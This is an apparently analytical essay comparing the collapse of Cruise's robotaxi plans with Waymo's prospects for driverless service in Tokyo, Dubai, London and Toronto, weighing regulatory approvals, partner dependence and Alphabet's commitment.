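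The Cruise case is almost no help in predicting whether Waymo will get permission to remove the safety driver, because Cruise's foreign plans ended before any authority in Tokyo or Dubai had to decide whether to let the public ride in its cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo needs that decision in all three cities.

The foreign partners of Waymo and Cruise have depended on American software. Nihon Kotsu can run a depot and Toyota can build cars, but neither could replace Waymo's driving system if the company withdrew, just as Honda could not replace Cruise's. Dubai did better because it could turn to other suppliers, though its commercial service started more than two years after the crown prince's ride. London already has other candidates, so Waymo's withdrawal would do less damage there than in a city that had waited for one company.

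The collapse of Cruise is a poor guide to Waymo's future. Cruise had no driverless service left to earn money or show that its cars were improving, whereas Waymo still has most of its business. Waymo also has no known dispute with the DMV about honesty, so it can concentrate on showing that its cars drive properly. Nor does it need a vehicle like Cruise's Origin, which had no steering wheel, because the Jaguars it is testing abroad have steering wheels and already carry passengers in the United States.

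Waymo's position is worse in one respect, because its cars drove into the closure near Burlingame even after its June remedy. Cruise had a single crash to explain and announced a software fix within about five weeks. But foreign authorities can check Waymo's fault more easily than Cruise's. Supervised tests could not safely reproduce a collision that left someone under a car, but they can check how cars handle construction sites. In Honda's trials, staff watched Cruise's cars recognise and avoid the cones there.

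Alphabet's public statements will be weak evidence of how long it intends to support Waymo. When Honda announced the Tokyo plan, Barra said GM's investment in the future of transportation was "more true today than ever", but GM stopped its funding 14 months later. Alphabet's spending is better evidence, as is whether Waymo keeps engineers and cars abroad while it works on the problem in the United States.

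Waymo has not announced any change to its foreign timetables, but this is only mildly reassuring. Honda restated its launch date for Tokyo the day after the DMV suspended Cruise, and Dubai was still promoting its Cruise service seven weeks later. The first serious sign of trouble for both cities came 29 days after the suspension, when Cruise decided to concentrate on one American market. For Waymo, the same interval ends on 10 December 2026. A similar decision by Waymo would be a stronger warning for London, Tokyo and Toronto than anything their own regulators have done so far.
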